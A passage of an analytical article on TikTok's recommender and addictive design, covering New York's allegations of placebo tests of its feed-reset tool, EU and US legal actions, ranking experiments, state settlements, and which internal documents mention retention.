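According to the complaint, TikTok gave thousands of people who tried to use Algo Refresh, including teenagers and children, a version that left their recommendations unchanged, though they believed they had reset their feeds. TikTok allegedly ran these "ghost" or placebo tests repeatedly in 2023 and compared how the placebo and the working version affected time on the app and advertising revenue.

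A placebo group does have a scientific purpose, which is to show how much use would have fallen without the reset. Suppose people who tap the reset button have been watching for 100 minutes a day. A week later, those with the working tool watch for 80 minutes and those with the placebo for 90. Half of the 20-minute fall would then have happened anyway, perhaps because people tap the button when they have already decided to cut down. A company that only compared use before and after would attribute the whole fall to the tool.

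But the people in these tests had asked for help, whereas those in the earlier experiment did not know a safeguard existed. In an internal message quoted in the complaint, a product manager for digital wellbeing objected that the feature was about transparency and control and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". TikTok could have avoided the deception by telling some users they would have to wait for the tool, although knowing this might have changed their behavior.

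To find out whether the tool helped people, TikTok would need to compare how much unwanted content each group still received. The complaint mentions only time and revenue, but TikTok may have measured other things, since James's lawyers had little reason to quote results that made the tests look more responsible.

James also alleges that TikTok described the tool as a reset when its effect was only temporary. If so, an old topic might have returned because the system had kept the user's earlier history, which would be a failure of the tool, or because the user began watching the topic again.

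TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. It told Reuters in a statement that "like most companies, we regularly test new products and features" to understand how they work in the real world. In that statement, TikTok defended testing in general but did not explain why people who asked for a reset should receive a tool that did nothing.

### Recommendation and the rest of the design

The European Commission also investigated TikTok, and on 6 February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that the company had breached the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. According to Hoang, the Commission considers that TikTok failed to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective measures" against the risks of addictive design. The recommender is one of several features the Commission criticised.

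After a preliminary finding, the company can reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it. The finding against TikTok mainly concerns heavier use. The legal question is whether TikTok did enough to reduce a risk, so the Commission does not need to identify the reward that TikTok's recommender is trained on or measure how much of the risk comes from recommendation alone.

Those contributions are hard to separate even in principle, because the effect of each feature depends on the others. A notification brings Ana back to the app, autoplay starts the next video, infinite scroll removes the natural place to stop, and the recommender selects what she sees. Autoplay would not keep her watching for long if every video bored her, and she would watch less of even a gripping feed if the app paused after each video.

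In the United States, Section 230 protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs usually argue that the company's own design caused the harm. Infinite scroll fits this argument easily because it works the same way whatever the videos contain. Recommendation is harder to fit because, although the company does the ranking, the harm that plaintiffs attribute to it often depends on videos other people posted.

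In California in February 2026, plaintiffs accused Meta and YouTube of manufacturing addiction, partly through their recommenders. Hoang presents the case as an attempt to target more than the hosting of content, which Section 230 covers. Reddick notes that Meta also faced trial in August 2026 in a case brought by four state attorneys general, who accused it of deliberately making its products addictive to minors. Both accusations concern addiction, which is closer to heavier use than to escalation.

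A verdict in such a case settles whether the company is liable. It includes a finding on recommendation alone only if the jurors or the judge answer a separate question about it. If they find that ranking, autoplay and notifications together harmed someone, the company may owe damages, but researchers learn little about what ranking would have done by itself.

Lawmakers have run into the same difficulty. The Kids Online Safety Act, a Senate bill by Blackburn and Blumenthal, would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors such as depression and compulsive use. The House left that requirement out of its own bill over free speech concerns. A draft French bill from January 2026 addresses recommendation more directly and would let courts hold a platform liable as a publisher for the material it promotes.

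Experiments can separate the effect of ranking from the effects of other design features more cleanly than court trials can. Hoang describes an experiment on X, published in *Science* in November 2025, in which a browser extension changed only the order of posts. Some users saw angry or hostile political posts first, and others saw calmer ones. After a week, users' feelings towards their political opponents had changed by an amount comparable to about three years of change in American attitudes. Scrolling and notifications were the same for everyone, so the order of the posts must explain the difference. The experiment doesn't show that X's own ranking has an effect of that size, because the researchers chose the new order.

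Hoang also cites a 2014 study of Facebook, in which hiding some emotional posts from people's feeds, whether positive or negative, reduced their activity. Hoang gives the drop as about five standard deviations, which is implausibly large for a change in behaviour and probably reflects how certain the result was. The drop itself still suggests that emotional material can keep people active even when it is unpleasant.

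### What the settlements require

In September 2026 TikTok agreed to pay up to $300 million and change how its app works for teenagers in Alabama to settle the state's lawsuit, which was due to be the first state case against the company to go to trial. Claims Journal reported in October that Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion and change its platforms in a settlement with nearly every state.

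A settlement doesn't establish whether the allegations were true. A company may settle because it expects to lose, because a trial would expose more documents, or because years of litigation would cost more.

About $5.3 billion of Meta's settlement, or 29%, depends on whether TikTok and Snap commit to similar changes and comparable payments. This term gives the states a financial reason to press Meta's competitors. It may also reflect a fear that teenagers would move to other apps if only Meta made its products less engaging. If that fear is justified, a company that acts alone to reduce heavy use risks losing users, even if most of them would welcome the change.

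TikTok's settlement could also produce useful evidence if the changes apply only in Alabama, because researchers could compare teenagers there with teenagers in neighbouring states, before and after the changes. This would be weaker than a randomised experiment, because the states differ in other ways, but outsiders could do it with donated viewing histories. Researchers could learn about recommendation this way only if TikTok changed the recommender separately from the other features.

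### Which documents mention retention

None of the quoted passages names retention as something that TikTok trained its recommender to maximise. Several name measures that are related to it.

| Document | Measure named | Relation to returning |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's 2023 review | Daily active users and "core metrics" | Daily users fall if people return less often |
| Press accounts of the withheld safeguard | "Stickiness", time on the platform | Stickiness usually reflects how many days a month people visit |
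| New York's complaint about the reset tool | Time on the app, advertising revenue | Indirect |
| Massachusetts's complaint | Keeping young users on the platform as long as possible | Indirect |
| The senators' letter | Retention and return rate | Appear only in the senators' questions |

These documents concern how TikTok judged changes to its product, not what its recommender learned to maximise. TikTok could have trained the recommender on watch time alone and still used daily active users to decide which version to keep. But repeatedly choosing versions this way can itself favour long-term effects, as in Krueger and colleagues' outer-loop experiments.

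According to Manila Bulletin (2024), Kentucky's complaint against TikTok alleges that an executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved a time-management feature on condition that it had a minimal effect on core metrics. Another executive allegedly said in a meeting that TikTok's videos encouraging people to leave the app were "useful" talking points but "not altogether effective". A company that applied this condition to every safety feature would reject any that worked by reducing use.

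The withheld safeguard fits that pattern less well. TikTok gave it to 90% of its American users while still measuring its effect on daily active users, so the measurement did not prevent the launch. The important question is how the company would have responded to a loss of users. Blackburn and Blumenthal asked whether TikTok had ever abandoned or significantly changed a safety feature after finding that it could affect engagement or growth.
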